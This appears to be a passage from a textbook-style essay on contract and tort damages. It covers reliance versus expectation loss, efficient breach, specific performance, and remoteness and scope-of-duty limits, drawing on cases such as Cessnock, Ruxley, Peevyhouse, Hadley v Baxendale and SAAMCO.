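In *Cessnock*, a council promised a company then called Cutty Sark a thirty-year lease at the local airport, and agreed first to take all reasonable steps to register a division of the land into lots by 30 September 2011. Cutty Sark moved in early under a licence and built an architect-designed hangar for nearly A$3.7 million. It ran adventure flights, an aircraft museum and a venue-hire business there, but could not make them profitable. The council then decided not to spend about A$1.3 million on the sewerage connection that the subdivision needed, so the company never got its lease. The council later acquired the hangar for A$1.

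The trial judge awarded the company A$1 as well. She thought that few people wanted space at the airport and that the company had shown it could not run its businesses at a profit. The New South Wales Court of Appeal awarded the full cost of the hangar, about A$6.15 million with interest, and all seven judges of the High Court of Australia upheld its decision. The businesses had failed at an undeveloped airport, and the company had no long lease to sell or borrow against. The council's own documents recorded growing demand for hangars, and the lease would have run until about 2041. The council could not prove that the company would have failed to earn back its money in that time.

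The award still looks generous. Before the parties signed, the company's own solicitor had written that a more modest building would cost about half as much and be more economically viable. It seems unlikely that the company would have recovered every dollar. But neither side asked the courts to find that it would have recovered only part of the money, so the courts had to choose between awarding all of it and awarding nothing.

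### A separate baseline or a way of proving expectation

Chief Justice Gageler thought that wasted spending was a separate category of loss and that the expectation measure capped the award. The other six judges treated wasted spending as a way of estimating the expectation loss. On their view, if nobody can show whether the contract would have made or lost money, the court assumes that the claimant would have broken even.

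The judges gave different reasons for this assumption. Some in *Amann* relied partly on the idea that businesses don't normally enter contracts that won't cover their costs. Four of the judges in *Cessnock* rejected that reason because businesses often make bad bargains. They relied instead on the uncertainty created by the defendant's breach, and said that the greater the uncertainty, the more evidence the defendant would need. Justice Gordon saw no need for a sliding scale. In the case note *Cessnock City Council v 123 259 932 Pty Ltd*, Mendes (2025) welcomes the decision for bringing long-awaited clarity, but the judges' disagreement could affect the damages.

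The four judges said that if the defendant proves a 10 per cent prospect that the claimant would not have recovered its spending, the court should reduce the award by 10 per cent. Justice Gordon wrote that the defendant can prove on the balance of probabilities that the claimant would have wasted the money anyway. If the council had proved a 40 per cent chance that the hangar would never have paid for itself, the company would have recovered about A$2.2 million under the four judges' approach and the full A$3.7 million under Justice Gordon's. If the chance had been 60 per cent, it would have recovered about A$1.5 million under the four judges' approach and nothing under Justice Gordon's.

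For an ordinary breach of contract, the six judges seem right that reliance is not a separate baseline. A true reliance baseline would give the builder with the losing contract $60,000. Chief Justice Gageler's ceiling reduces this to $40,000, which is the expectation loss. The American Restatement calls reliance an alternative measure, but it too deducts any loss the defendant can prove the claimant would have made.

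The label can still matter when a contract excludes some kinds of loss. In *Soteria Insurance v IBM* (2022), the contract excluded claims for lost profits, but the English Court of Appeal allowed the customer to recover its wasted spending as a different type of loss. Chief Justice Gageler relied on this decision. But what the parties probably meant by "loss of profit" can also explain it, without giving reliance its own baseline.

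### The cost of putting things right

A court that uses the expectation baseline must still put a price on the missing performance. It can award the cost of doing the work properly (the cost of cure) or the amount by which the bad work reduces the value of the property, and these figures can differ greatly.

In *Ruxley Electronics v Forsyth* (1995), a builder had agreed to make Forsyth a swimming pool 7 feet 6 inches deep, but its greatest depth was only 6 feet 9 inches. The pool was still safe for diving, and the shortfall did not reduce the value of the property. Making the pool deeper would have meant rebuilding it, at a cost of £21,560. The trial judge awarded Forsyth £2,500 for the pleasure he had lost. The Court of Appeal awarded him the full cost of rebuilding, but the House of Lords restored the £2,500.

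The Lords thought it unreasonable to spend so much for so little benefit, and the trial judge had found that Forsyth did not intend to rebuild. Forsyth then promised to spend the money on a new pool, but the Lords held that a claimant could not create a loss by making such a promise. Lord Mustill added that people often pay for things that matter to them but do not raise the value of their property, and that damages should reflect this.

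The Supreme Court of Oklahoma's decision in *Peevyhouse v. Garland Coal & Mining Co* (1962) is harsher. Willie and Lucille Peevyhouse leased their land for five years to a mining company, which promised to restore it afterwards. The company took the coal but did not restore the land. According to Wiki Law School's *Peevyhouse v. Garland*, the restoration would have cost about $29,000 and raised the value of the land by only $300. The jury awarded $5,000, which the court cut to $300. The court accepted that damages are ordinarily measured by the cost of the work, but made an exception where the broken promise is incidental to the main purpose of the contract and the cost is grossly disproportionate to the economic benefit.

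The Restatement gives an example with the opposite result. A builder abandons a $10,000 monument in someone's garden after laying the foundation, and another builder would charge $6,000 to finish it. The monument is so ugly that it would lower the price of the house, but the owner still recovers the $6,000.

| Example | Cost of cure | Gain in market value from full performance | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
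| The ugly monument | $6,000 | none | $6,000 |
| *Ruxley* | £21,560 | none | £2,500 |
| *Peevyhouse* | $29,000 | $300 | $300 |

All three awards are supposed to protect the expectation interest, which supports Craswell's complaint about remedies that share a name. The first two are fairly easy to reconcile, because the owner of the monument has only a foundation, while Forsyth had a pool he could swim and dive in.

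*Peevyhouse* is harder to defend. Restoring the land may have been incidental for a company that wanted coal, but it mattered to the owners. The $300 reflects what a buyer would have paid for the improvement, and the Peevyhouses were not selling. An award like the one in *Ruxley* would have reflected the promise's greater value to them, and the jury may have been roughly attempting that when it awarded $5,000. But there is no obvious way to calculate such a sum, and according to Wiki Law School, $5,000 was more than the whole farm was worth.

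The full $29,000 would probably have overcompensated the Peevyhouses, since they could have kept the money and left the land unrestored. But the company had agreed to do the work as part of the price of the coal. According to a passage in a case brief from Occidental College, the company had taken the benefits of the contract and now wanted to deny the Peevyhouses theirs. By paying $300 instead of restoring the land, it saved about $28,700.

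## Whether a party may breach and pay

The mining company in *Peevyhouse* in effect paid $300 to get out of its promise. Any award of compensation can work like this. If a court makes defendants pay for a loss but doesn't forbid them to cause it, people who expect to gain more than the loss can cause it and pay, so the baseline used to measure the loss also sets the price of causing it.

### Property rules and liability rules

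Lawyers usually discuss this choice in the terms that Calabresi and Melamed (1972) introduced in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. The law first decides who has an entitlement, such as whether a neighbour is entitled to clean air or a factory is entitled to pollute. It then decides how to protect that entitlement. Under a property rule, nobody can take the entitlement without the holder's consent, so the holder can name a price or refuse to sell. Under a liability rule, anyone can take or destroy it by paying a price that a court or another public body sets. If an entitlement is inalienable, the holder cannot sell it even to a willing buyer. For example, people cannot sell themselves into slavery.

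The same thing can have all three kinds of protection. The owner of a house can refuse a neighbour's offer, but the government can take the house for a road if it pays compensation, and the law may not enforce a sale the owner agreed to while drunk.

Liability rules are useful when bargaining would fail. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town whose 100,000 residents would each pay $100 for a park, or $10 million in total. The land belongs to 1,000 people who each value their plot at $8,000, or $8 million in total. The park is worth creating, but every owner has a reason to hold out for a share of the extra $2 million. If enough of them do, there will be no park. A price set by a public body solves this problem. Bargaining over accidents is hardly possible, because a driver cannot negotiate in advance with every pedestrian he might hit.

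But the price may be wrong. Suppose an owner is so attached to his plot that he values it at $12,000, but similar plots sell for $10,000. Someone who values the plot at $11,000 and can take it at the market price gains $1,000 by doing so, while the owner loses $2,000.

More generally, let L be the true loss and D the damages. People will cause the loss whenever they expect to gain more than D. If an error in the baseline sets D below L, some people will cause the loss even though they gain less than L, and if it sets D above L, some will hold back even though they would have gained more than L. In Yelderman's factory example, deducting the harm from lawful emissions cut the damages for slightly exceeding the lawful level to a tenth.

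### The cement plant in *Boomer*

*Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970), decided by New York's highest court, is the standard example of a court replacing a property rule with a liability rule. Dirt, smoke and vibration from a cement plant near Albany were damaging the property of seven neighbours. The trial court put their total permanent loss at $185,000. The plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people.

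Before *Boomer*, New York courts granted an injunction against any nuisance that caused substantial damage, however much the injunction would cost the defendant. One such injunction barred a pulp mill worth over $1 million from polluting a farmer's stream, although the farmer's loss was small. In *Boomer*, the court granted an injunction but said it would lift the order once the company paid the neighbours for their permanent loss.

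An unconditional injunction would not necessarily have closed the plant, because the neighbours could have agreed to let it keep running for a price anywhere between $185,000 and what the plant was worth to the company. The judges also considered giving the company 18 months to stop the dust, but rejected this because the whole cement industry had the same problem and one company could not be expected to solve it by a deadline.

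Judge Jasen, dissenting, accused the majority of "licensing a continuing wrong". He thought that once the company had paid, it would have no reason to reduce the dust. The majority replied that the risk of having to pay would encourage research. That may be true of other plants, but Jasen seems right about this one, since cleaner air would no longer save the company any money. The trial court had let the neighbours sue again as further damage occurred, which would have given the company a continuing reason to reduce the dust but led to repeated lawsuits.

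The damages also covered only the seven neighbours. Jasen pointed out that fine dust endangers public health, but the majority left that problem to public agencies. Even the neighbours' losses were hard to estimate. According to Wiki Law School's *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement*, all but one of them later settled, and the court awarded the last one $175,000, almost as much as the original figure for all seven.

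### A seller, a buyer and a higher bidder

Expectation damages are a liability rule for promises, meaning that a party may breach if it pays the other party the value of performance. Under the theory of efficient breach, they are justified because they lead people to break contracts only when breach creates more value than performance. This would explain why the law pays a claimant for something he never had, a puzzle raised by Fuller and Perdue.

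In *Efficient Breach*, Klass (2014) explains the theory with an example. A seller agrees to make goods for a buyer at $10 a unit, and each unit costs $8 to make. The buyer will spend another $6 turning each unit into a product that sells for $18, so a unit is worth $12 to the buyer. Each side expects to make $2 a unit. Then a third party makes the seller an offer, and the seller cannot supply both. The buyer has not yet paid or spent anything, and cannot get the goods elsewhere.

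If the seller breaches, expectation damages are $2 a unit. Reliance damages are zero, assuming the buyer passed up no other deal. The table shows the seller's profit per unit if the third party offers the goods' full value to it. The last two rows deal with a rise in the seller's costs instead of a better offer.

| What changes | Seller performs | Seller breaches and pays expectation damages | Seller breaches and pays reliance damages | What creates more value |
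|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of $11 | $2 | $1 | $3 | Performance |
| Offer of $13 | $2 | $3 | $5 | Breach |
| Costs rise to $11 | −$1 | −$2 | $0 | Performance |
| Costs rise to $13 | −$3 | −$2 | $0 | Breach |

With expectation damages, the seller's most profitable choice is the right one in every row. With reliance damages, the seller always breaches. This is a mistake when the offer is $11, because goods worth $12 to the buyer go to someone who values them less. It is also a mistake when costs rise to $11, because the goods would still be worth $12 to the buyer.

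The same problem arises if the buyer has already spent money, say $2 of its $6, on preparations that a breach would waste. A unit is now worth $14 to the buyer because it needs to spend only $4 more. Expectation damages are $4, so the seller breaches only for an offer above $14. Reliance damages are $2, so the seller breaches even for an offer of $13.

### Damages that are too low

The seller gains by breaching whenever someone offers more than the contract price plus the damages. Every dollar of the buyer's loss that the court leaves out of the damages lowers this threshold by a dollar. If the buyer in Klass's example can prove only 50 cents of its $2 profit with reasonable certainty, the seller will breach for an offer of $11.

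The theory therefore supports more generous damages than courts often award. In an example from Craswell's *Instrumental Theories of Compensation*, a collector needs a particular widget to complete a set. He values it at $250, although its market value is $50. If the damages are $50, the seller may breach and sell the widget to someone who values it at $150. To prevent this, the court would have to award what the widget is worth to the collector. Lord Mustill made a similar point in *Ruxley*.

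Klass adds that the seller may not know how much the buyer stands to lose. The cement company learned what it would have to pay before deciding whether to continue, but a seller considering a breach usually has to guess what a court will award. Claimants also often recover less than they lost, because litigation is expensive and some losses are hard to prove.

### When the parties can bargain

Courts could instead order sellers to perform. This remedy, called specific performance, protects the buyer by a property rule. If a third party offers $13, the seller will pay up to $3 a unit to be released from the contract, and the buyer will accept anything over $2. They might agree on $2.50. The third party still gets the goods, but the buyer shares the gain, whereas under expectation damages the seller keeps all of it.

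Bargaining can also correct damages that are too low. If the seller could breach without paying anything and another buyer offered $11, the original buyer could still get the goods by raising its own price to $11.50. The economist Ronald Coase argued more generally that if people can trade legal rights easily, the rights will end up with whoever values them most. The choice of remedy then mainly affects how the parties divide the gain.

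This weakens the case for expectation damages by showing that other remedies can be equally efficient. The theory depends on the assumption that negotiating a release would cost too much. In the example, the third party's offer of $13 creates only $1 of extra value per unit, which a long negotiation could easily use up. But a buyer who claims damages also has to negotiate a settlement or go to court, so neither remedy is obviously cheaper in general.

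The remedy may also affect whether people are willing to bargain. *How Law Frames Moral Intuitions* reports an experiment in which whether specific performance was available strongly influenced participants' moral judgments and their willingness to negotiate.

### Theft and promises

Daniel Friedmann, a law professor, argued in *The Efficient Breach Fallacy* (1989) that the theory of efficient breach would also justify "efficient theft". Suppose a bicycle is worth 200 to its owner and 300 to a neighbour. If the neighbour takes it without asking and pays 200, the owner has no financial loss and the bicycle goes to the person who values it more. Yet few people would say the neighbour should be free to do this.

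Calabresi and Melamed had already considered why the law does not just charge thieves the value of what they take. They argued that a court can only estimate what something is worth to its owner, and that a thief, unlike a careless driver, knows whose property he is taking and could have offered to buy it. The law therefore adds a penalty, so that people cannot turn property rules into liability rules whenever they like.

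This is a good answer about theft, but it strengthens Friedmann's objection to efficient breach, because the seller also knows who will lose the goods and can telephone the buyer. A better reply is that the owner of the bicycle never agreed to anything, but the parties to a contract can decide what should happen if one of them doesn't perform. That reply works only if they have agreed to payment as an alternative to performance.

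In a passage quoted by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin objects that the contents of legal obligations in contract "do not correspond to the moral obligations" that promises create. Morally, someone who has promised to deliver goods ought to deliver them, even if a stranger offers more. Shiffrin thinks that decent people should be able to accept the reasons behind the law, and that they can hardly accept that it should encourage them to break promises for profit. She does not think that the law must enforce every moral duty.

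One reply is that courts can refuse to order performance without approving of the breach, for example because they may want to avoid supervising a reluctant seller. Defending the remedy this way means giving up the claim, made by some early supporters of the theory, that the law should encourage breach. Klass says that few economists would now defend the theory in its simple form. Even on its own terms, the theory does not excuse a buyer who receives the goods and then refuses to pay, because that breach only moves money from one party to the other.

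### How people judge a deliberate breach

Wilkinson-Ryan and Baron (2009), in *Moral Judgment and Moral Heuristics in Breach of Contract*, used online questionnaires to test whether ordinary people see breach as the theory does. In one experiment, a contractor failed to finish renovating a house. In some questions he had left for a better-paid job, and in others a neighbour had carelessly caused a gas leak that kept him from working. The homeowner's loss was the same in both cases, and participants decided how much the person responsible should pay.

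In *Breach Is For Suckers* (Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman 2010), participants tended to make the careless neighbour pay only for the loss but wanted to punish the contractor. On average, they set damages for breach at 2.19 times the expectation loss. Even if the contractor paid the damages they had set, they rated the breach above 5 on a scale from 1 (not immoral) to 7 (extremely immoral). Three quarters thought he ought to do the work instead of paying, and two thirds thought a court should make him do it.

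Evidence is mixed on whether people consider breach immoral. In *Morality, Compensation, and the Contractual Obligation*, most participants did not consider it immoral if the other party received full compensation, but they objected when the breaching party profited and the other party did not. People may therefore disapprove less of breach itself than of someone gaining at another's expense.

People answering a questionnaire also have no money at stake. In Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), *Demand for Breach*, participants played for real money and could break a promise to share it with a partner. About 19 per cent were willing to break the promise for any profit at all, and about 28 per cent refused even for the largest sum on offer. This suggests that many people will give up money to keep their word, although it did not test efficient breach, because the partner received no compensation.

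### Contracts that offer a choice

In *The Myth of Efficient Breach* (2011), Daniel Markovits and Alan Schwartz answer the moral objection by reinterpreting the promise. They argue that businesses experienced with contracts promise either to deliver the goods or to pay what the goods are worth to the buyer, so a seller who pays has kept the promise.

A buyer might well agree to let the seller breach and pay damages in return for a lower price. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that someone will offer the seller in Klass's example $13. The right to breach would earn the seller an extra $1 a unit if the offer came, so it is worth 10 cents a unit in advance. The buyer makes $2 either way, so it has good reason to grant the right for a few cents off the price. If it insists on performance, it might later negotiate a share of the $1, but it will probably pay more for the goods.

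This shows why companies might want such a term, but not that they have agreed to one. Most contracts say that the seller will deliver, without mentioning a choice to pay instead. Klass and Shiffrin have both criticised the argument. Wilkinson-Ryan (2010), in *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?*, found that participants were more willing to breach for profit if the contract fixed the damages. The argument is therefore most convincing for contracts that explicitly set a price for not performing.

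### When courts order performance

English and American judges order specific performance only if damages would be inadequate. They usually order it for sales of land, because they treat every piece of land as unique, and they may order it for a rare painting or for supplies the buyer cannot get elsewhere. A buyer of ordinary wheat receives money, which can be used to buy wheat from another seller. The rule exists partly because the older common-law courts mainly awarded money, and the separate Court of Chancery stepped in only where money was not enough.

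Courts also have practical reasons to award damages instead of ordering performance. In *Co-operative Insurance Society v Argyll Stores* (1997), a supermarket company closed a loss-making shop in Sheffield with about nineteen years left on a lease that required it to keep the shop open. The Court of Appeal ordered it to reopen, but the House of Lords held that the landlord should receive only damages. Lord Hoffmann thought the order might lead to repeated disputes about whether the company was complying, with punishment for contempt of court if it was not. The order could also cost the company far more than the closure cost the landlord, and the landlord could then demand a high price for releasing the company from it. The neighbours of the cement plant would have had a similar advantage.

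According to the American Restatement, contract remedies traditionally aim to compensate the person who received the promise, not to compel the person who made it to perform. Standen, in *The Fallacy of Full Compensation*, defends the preference for damages but cites a study by Douglas Laycock that casts doubt on how much it matters. Laycock examined 1,400 cases on injunctions and similar orders and concluded that claimants usually get the order they want.

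Civil-law countries, whose private law is based mainly on codes, start from the opposite rule. Under section 241 of the German Civil Code, a contract entitles each party to demand what the other promised, and article 1221 of the French Civil Code likewise allows a claim for performance. The claimant does not have to show that money would be inadequate. But neither country's courts will order the impossible or physically force an employee to work.

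Both codes also limit the right to performance when it would cost far more than it is worth to the claimant. Restoring the Peevyhouses' farm might fall under that limit. But the French exception protects only a party in good faith, and a company that preferred to keep its money might not qualify.

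## Foreseeability and remoteness limits

Even after choosing a baseline, a court may find far more loss than it is willing to make the defendant pay for. Suppose a careless driver dents a plumber's van. While the van is in the garage, the plumber misses a job, so a leaking pipe ruins a shop. The shop closes, and its assistant takes work in another town, where a falling tile injures her. None of this would have happened without the collision, so the but-for test excludes none of these losses.

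Judges limit recoverable losses in two main ways. They reject some losses as too remote, usually because the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen them. They also reject foreseeable losses that the defendant's duty was not meant to prevent. For example, someone who values a house for a mortgage lender can foresee that house prices may fall, but the duty is not meant to protect the lender from that fall, because the lender did not ask for a forecast.

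### Remoteness in contract

The leading case is *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). The crankshaft of a Gloucester flour mill broke, and the millers sent it by carrier to Greenwich as a pattern for a new one. The carriers delivered it several days late, which kept the mill idle longer. A jury awarded some damages for lost profits, but the Court of Exchequer ordered a new trial.

The court set out a rule with two limbs. A claimant can recover a loss that arises naturally from the breach, in the usual course of things, or one that both parties may reasonably be supposed to have had in mind, when they made the contract, as the probable result of breaking it. The millers could not recover their lost profits under either limb, because a miller might well have a spare shaft, and the judges assumed that nobody had told the carriers that this mill had none.

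The second limb gives customers with unusual risks a reason to disclose them. Suppose one parcel in a hundred arrives late. A delay costs most customers 100 but costs one in twenty of them 10,000, so the expected loss is 1 for an ordinary customer and 100 for an unusual one. The carrier can prevent delay by spending another 20 on a parcel, which is worthwhile only for the unusual customers. If they identify themselves, the carrier can charge them for special handling. If the carrier had to pay for every loss without knowing which customers were unusual, its expected liability would average 5.95 a parcel. It would not spend the 20 on anyone, and ordinary customers would pay 5.95 to cover an expected loss of 1. The argument is weaker if the carrier has no competitors, because a customer who reveals how much a delivery matters may face a higher price.

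In *The Heron II* (1967), the House of Lords considered how likely a loss has to be for a claimant to recover it in contract. A ship carrying 3,000 tons of sugar to Basra arrived about nine days late, after the price had fallen by a little over £1 a ton. The sugar's owners recovered the difference. Lord Reid asked whether the shipowner should have realised that such a loss was "not unlikely", which could mean considerably less than an even chance. He gave the example of the top card of a shuffled pack, which is not unlikely to be a diamond, although the odds are three to one against, but is unlikely to be the nine of diamonds.

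### A ship returned nine days late

In *Transfield Shipping Inc. v Mercator Shipping Inc. (The Achilleas)* (2008), the House of Lords considered whether foreseeability is enough to make a loss recoverable. Charterers had hired a ship at $16,750 a day and had to return it by 2 May 2004. Rates had more than doubled, and the owners agreed to let the ship for four to six months at $39,500 a day to a new charterer, who could cancel if it was not available by 8 May. Delays at a Japanese port delayed its return until 11 May, and by then rates had fallen again. To keep the new charter, the owners had to cut the rate to $31,500 a day.

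The owners claimed the lost $8,000 a day for the whole of the new charter, a total of $1,364,584.37. The charterers offered the difference between the market rate and the contract rate for the nine days they were late, a total of $158,301.17. The owners' figure follows from the expectation baseline, since they would have had the better charter if the ship had come back on time. The trial judge, the Court of Appeal and most of the arbitrators accepted it, because missing the next charter was a "not unlikely" result of returning a ship late.

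The House of Lords unanimously awarded the smaller sum, but HSF Kramer's *Contractual damages* (2008), a law firm's note, points out that the judges gave different reasons. Lord Hoffmann treated foreseeability as only a presumption about what the parties intended. In his view, a court should ask which risks the parties would reasonably have understood the charterers to be accepting, just as it would interpret any other term of the contract. Everyone in the shipping market thought that liability for late return was limited to the market difference for the days of delay. Someone who accepts a large and unpredictable risk will normally charge for it, so imposing the risk afterwards gives the other side protection it did not pay for.

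The point about price is good, but the argument is partly circular. People in shipping expected limited liability largely because lawyers had told them this was the law, and no reported case had tested it. Lord Hoffmann expected departures from the ordinary rule to be unusual outside markets with such settled expectations. English judges have since mostly applied the ordinary rule and treated assumed responsibility as an exception, while Singapore's Court of Appeal has rejected Lord Hoffmann's approach.

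### Remoteness in tort

English courts once made a careless defendant pay for all the direct consequences of an act, foreseeable or not. In a 1921 case, a plank fell into a ship's hold and struck a spark, which ignited petrol vapour and destroyed the ship. The ship's hirers had to pay for the loss, although nobody could have expected a falling plank to start a fire.

The Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, abandoned this rule in *The Wagon Mound* (1961). A ship's operators had carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and burned the wharf. The trial judge found that the operators could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. The Privy Council held them not liable for the fire, because defendants pay only for the kind of damage they could reasonably have foreseen.

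The outcome can therefore depend on how a court describes the kind of damage. The oil had foreseeably fouled the wharf's slipways, so if the kind had been "damage to the wharf", the wharf's owners would have won. In a second case about the same fire, the owners of two burned ships won. The evidence in that case showed that the engineer of the ship that spilled the oil should have recognised a slight risk of fire and had no good reason to ignore it.

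The defendant has to foresee the kind of harm, but not its severity. The thin-skull rule, which also arose in *Athey v Leonati*, therefore still applies. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), molten metal burned a worker's lip. The burn triggered cancer in tissue that was already vulnerable, and he died. His employer was liable for the death because a burn was foreseeable.

American courts often reach similar results by asking which risks made the conduct wrongful. Under the Restatement on physical and emotional harm, a defendant is liable only for harm that results from those risks. The standard example is an adult who gives a child a loaded gun, which the child drops on a friend's foot. The adult would be liable if the gun went off and shot someone, but not for the bruised foot, because dropping an unloaded gun would have caused the same injury.

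### Why tort reaches further

A slight risk of fire was enough for liability in the second *Wagon Mound* case, but it would not have met Lord Reid's test for contract in *The Heron II*. He explained that people making a contract can warn each other about unusual risks. Tort victims usually have no such chance, as when a worker with a precancerous lip is splashed with molten metal. Liability for deceit extends further, to unforeseeable losses.

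This reason for the difference does not apply when a careless professional breaks a contract and commits a tort by the same act. In *Wellesley Partners v Withers* (2015), the Court of Appeal therefore applied the contract test to a client's financial losses, even though the client could also sue in tort. Otherwise a client could avoid the contract test by suing in tort for the same mistake.

In *Armstead v Royal & Sun Alliance Insurance Company Ltd* (2024), the UK Supreme Court also noted a "surprising absence of authority" on who has to prove that a loss is too remote, in a passage quoted by the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2024). Lorna Armstead was driving a hired Mini when a careless van driver hit it. Her contract required her to pay the hire company's daily rate while the car was off the road, for up to thirty days, and this came to £1,560. Three courts refused to make the van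 driver's insurer pay.

The UK Supreme Court allowed her claim. Courts normally refuse to compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness, but this loss resulted from damage to a car in her possession. The majority thought such a sum would be too remote if it was not a reasonable estimate of the hire company's likely loss, because a driver can foresee an ordinary hire charge but not an arbitrary one. The insurer had to prove that the sum was unreasonable but offered no evidence.

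### A second counterfactual

In the early 1990s, British property prices fell sharply and many borrowers defaulted. Lenders who had relied on careless valuations sued the valuers for their entire loss. Three of these claims reached the House of Lords together in *South Australian Asset Management Corporation v York Montague Ltd* (1996), known as *SAAMCO*. In each, the lender would not have made the loan if it had known the property's true value.

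The Court of Appeal had begun with the usual baseline and awarded the lenders their whole loss. Lord Hoffmann called this "the wrong place to begin". A court must first decide what kind of loss the valuer had a duty to prevent, which depends on the purpose of a valuation. A lender uses a valuation to judge how much security it has at current prices, and decides for itself whether the borrower is reliable and whether prices might fall.

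Lord Hoffmann's example was a mountaineer who asks a doctor about his knee. The doctor carelessly says that the knee is fit, so the mountaineer goes on a climb that he would otherwise have cancelled. He is injured on the climb for reasons unrelated to his knee. The bad advice is a but-for cause of the injury, and injury is a foreseeable result of climbing. But the doctor is not liable, because the mountaineer would have suffered the same injury if the knee had been sound.

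The court therefore first compares the claimant's position with what it would have been if the adviser had taken care, which gives the loss caused by the negligence. It then excludes any loss the claimant would have suffered even if the adviser's statement had been true.

Suppose a lender advances 90 on a property valued at 100. Its true value is 70, and after the market falls it sells for 40. Ignoring interest, the lender has lost 50. With a careful valuation it would not have lent and would have lost nothing, so measured against that outcome its loss is the full 50. If the property had really been worth 100, the lender would have had another 30 of security. The House of Lords in effect assumed that this 30 would have survived the fall in the market, so the property would have sold for 70 and the lender would still have lost 20. The valuer therefore pays only the remaining 30.

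The award is the lower of the lender's actual loss (the loan minus the sale price) and the overvaluation (the valuation minus the true value) (The Lawyer, *The top 10 cases of 1996*). If the market had not fallen and the property had sold for 70, the lender would have lost 20 and recovered all of it. Magrath (1996), in *Valuers not liable for property market losses*, reports that the limit reduced the damages in two of the three appeals. It made no difference in the third, where the award of about £7.3 million was already less than the overvaluation.

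Claims for breach of warranty over the violin also use the second imagined world, in which the seller's false statement is true. If the valuer had guaranteed the figure of 100, he would have owed 30 on the day of the loan, which is the same as the limit. The result therefore looks fair, since a valuer who only promised to take care should hardly pay more than one who guaranteed the value.

The assumption about the extra 30 is harder to defend. Property prices in the example fell by three-sevenths, so a property worth 100 would more realistically have sold for about 57. The lender would then have lost 33 anyway, and the valuer would owe only 17.

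| | Sale price | Lender's loss | Valuer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful valuation, so no loan | – | 0 | 50 |
| Valuation true, extra 30 survives the fall (*SAAMCO*) | 70 | 20 | 30 |
| Valuation true, extra value falls with the market | 57 | 33 | 17 |

### The purpose of the advice

Lord Leggatt saw force in this criticism in the UK Supreme Court case *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021), but did not change the method for valuers. The case showed how much harder the second comparison is for other kinds of advice. The building society had bought interest-rate swaps, contracts that protected it against changes in rates over the life of its mortgages. Its regulator required it to hold more capital if its accounts were volatile. In 2006 its accountants wrongly told it that it could use hedge accounting, which would have smoothed out changes in the value of the swaps.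 When the mistake came to light in 2013, the society did not have enough capital to keep the swaps. Interest rates had fallen, so closing them early was very expensive.

The accountants argued that the society would have suffered the same loss if their advice had been right, and the society responded with its own hypothetical scenarios. Lord Hodge and Lord Sales, for the majority, thought these arguments had led the Court of Appeal into error. They held that a court should ask what risk the adviser's duty was meant to guard against and whether that risk caused the loss, and that the *SAAMCO* comparison is only a cross-check. The society had asked about hedge accounting to find out whether it could afford to hold the swaps, so the accountants were liable for the cost of having to close them. The society recovered half because its overambitious use of the swaps had contributed to the loss.

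The second comparison sometimes makes little sense. Lord Leggatt gave the example of a solicitor who fails to tell a lender that the borrower was once bankrupt. If the borrower defaults, it is not much use to ask whether he would have repaid the loan had he never been bankrupt, because the bankruptcy was a warning about exactly the risk that came about.

The same judges decided *Khan v Meadows* (2021) on the same day. Ms Meadows had asked her doctors whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, a bleeding disorder, and Dr Khan carelessly led her to believe she did not. Her son was born with haemophilia and, by coincidence, autism. With correct advice she would have had tests and ended the pregnancy, so on the usual baseline she would have had neither set of costs. Damages for both conditions would have been about £9 million, and for haemophilia alone less than a fifth of that, according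 to figures in Gatehouse Chambers' *What Is The Scope Of Duty in Clinical (and Other Professional) Negligence* (2021).

The court awarded only the costs of the haemophilia, because that was the risk the mother had consulted the doctors about. The cross-check gave the same answer, since her son would still have had autism if she had not been a carrier. Hailsham Chambers' *Khan v Meadows Case Note* describes Lord Burrows's further argument that the doctor would owe nothing for the autism of a child born without haemophilia, so it would be odd if she had to pay for it merely because the child had both conditions.

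These cases also divide the burden of proof slightly awkwardly. The claimant must show that the loss falls within the scope of the duty, but under *Armstead* the defendant must show that a loss in tort is too remote.

### Wright's three limits

Wright argues in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility* (2003) that three principles explain most of the American decisions, and that it would be reasonable to give defendants the burden of proof on all three. Defendants are not liable for harm that would have occurred anyway without any wrongful conduct, or if a later event displaces the wrong as the responsible cause. They are liable only for harm that occurs while one of the foreseeable risks that made their conduct wrongful is unfolding.

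Under the rule that many American scholars prefer, the harm must match one of the risks that made the conduct negligent. Wright thinks this rule needs too many exceptions. For example, it does not easily explain why defendants are liable to unforeseeable rescuers. His own principle covers a rescuer hurt by a danger that the defendant foreseeably created. It can also accommodate the thin-skull rule, because it doesn't require the severity of the injury to be foreseeable.

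Wright also changes the loaded gun example so that the dropped gun does not go off, but hits the friend's foot and makes him fire his own gun, which wounds a third child. The injury matches the risk, because someone has been shot. Yet the adult should not be liable, since it made no difference that the first gun was loaded. Wright argues that whatever made the conduct wrongful must have helped to cause the injury. This seems right, and it is close to Lord Hoffmann's point about the knee.

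It is less clear when a risk has played out. Wright borrows a comparison from Judge Andrews's dissent in *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad* (1928). Andrews likened the consequences of an act to streams that stay distinct for a while after joining a river, then disappear into it. In that case, railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a parcel from his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and the shock knocked over scales at the far end of the platform, injuring Mrs Palsgraf. New York's highest court rejected her claim four to three. Chief Judge Cardozo held that the guards had not wronged her, because nobody could have foreseen a danger to someone standing where she was.

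Andrews thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, and that courts decline to follow the consequences beyond some point. "This is not logic," he wrote. "It is practical politics." The same disagreement appears in the 2021 cases. Lord Burrows regarded the scope of a duty as a question of policy, while Lord Hodge and Lord Sales thought the policy was already settled and judges now only had to identify the duty's purpose. Pang (2021), in *Principle, Pragmatism, and Policy in Determining the Scope of the Duty*, notes that the judges were unanimous about the results but disagreed about how to formulate the principle.

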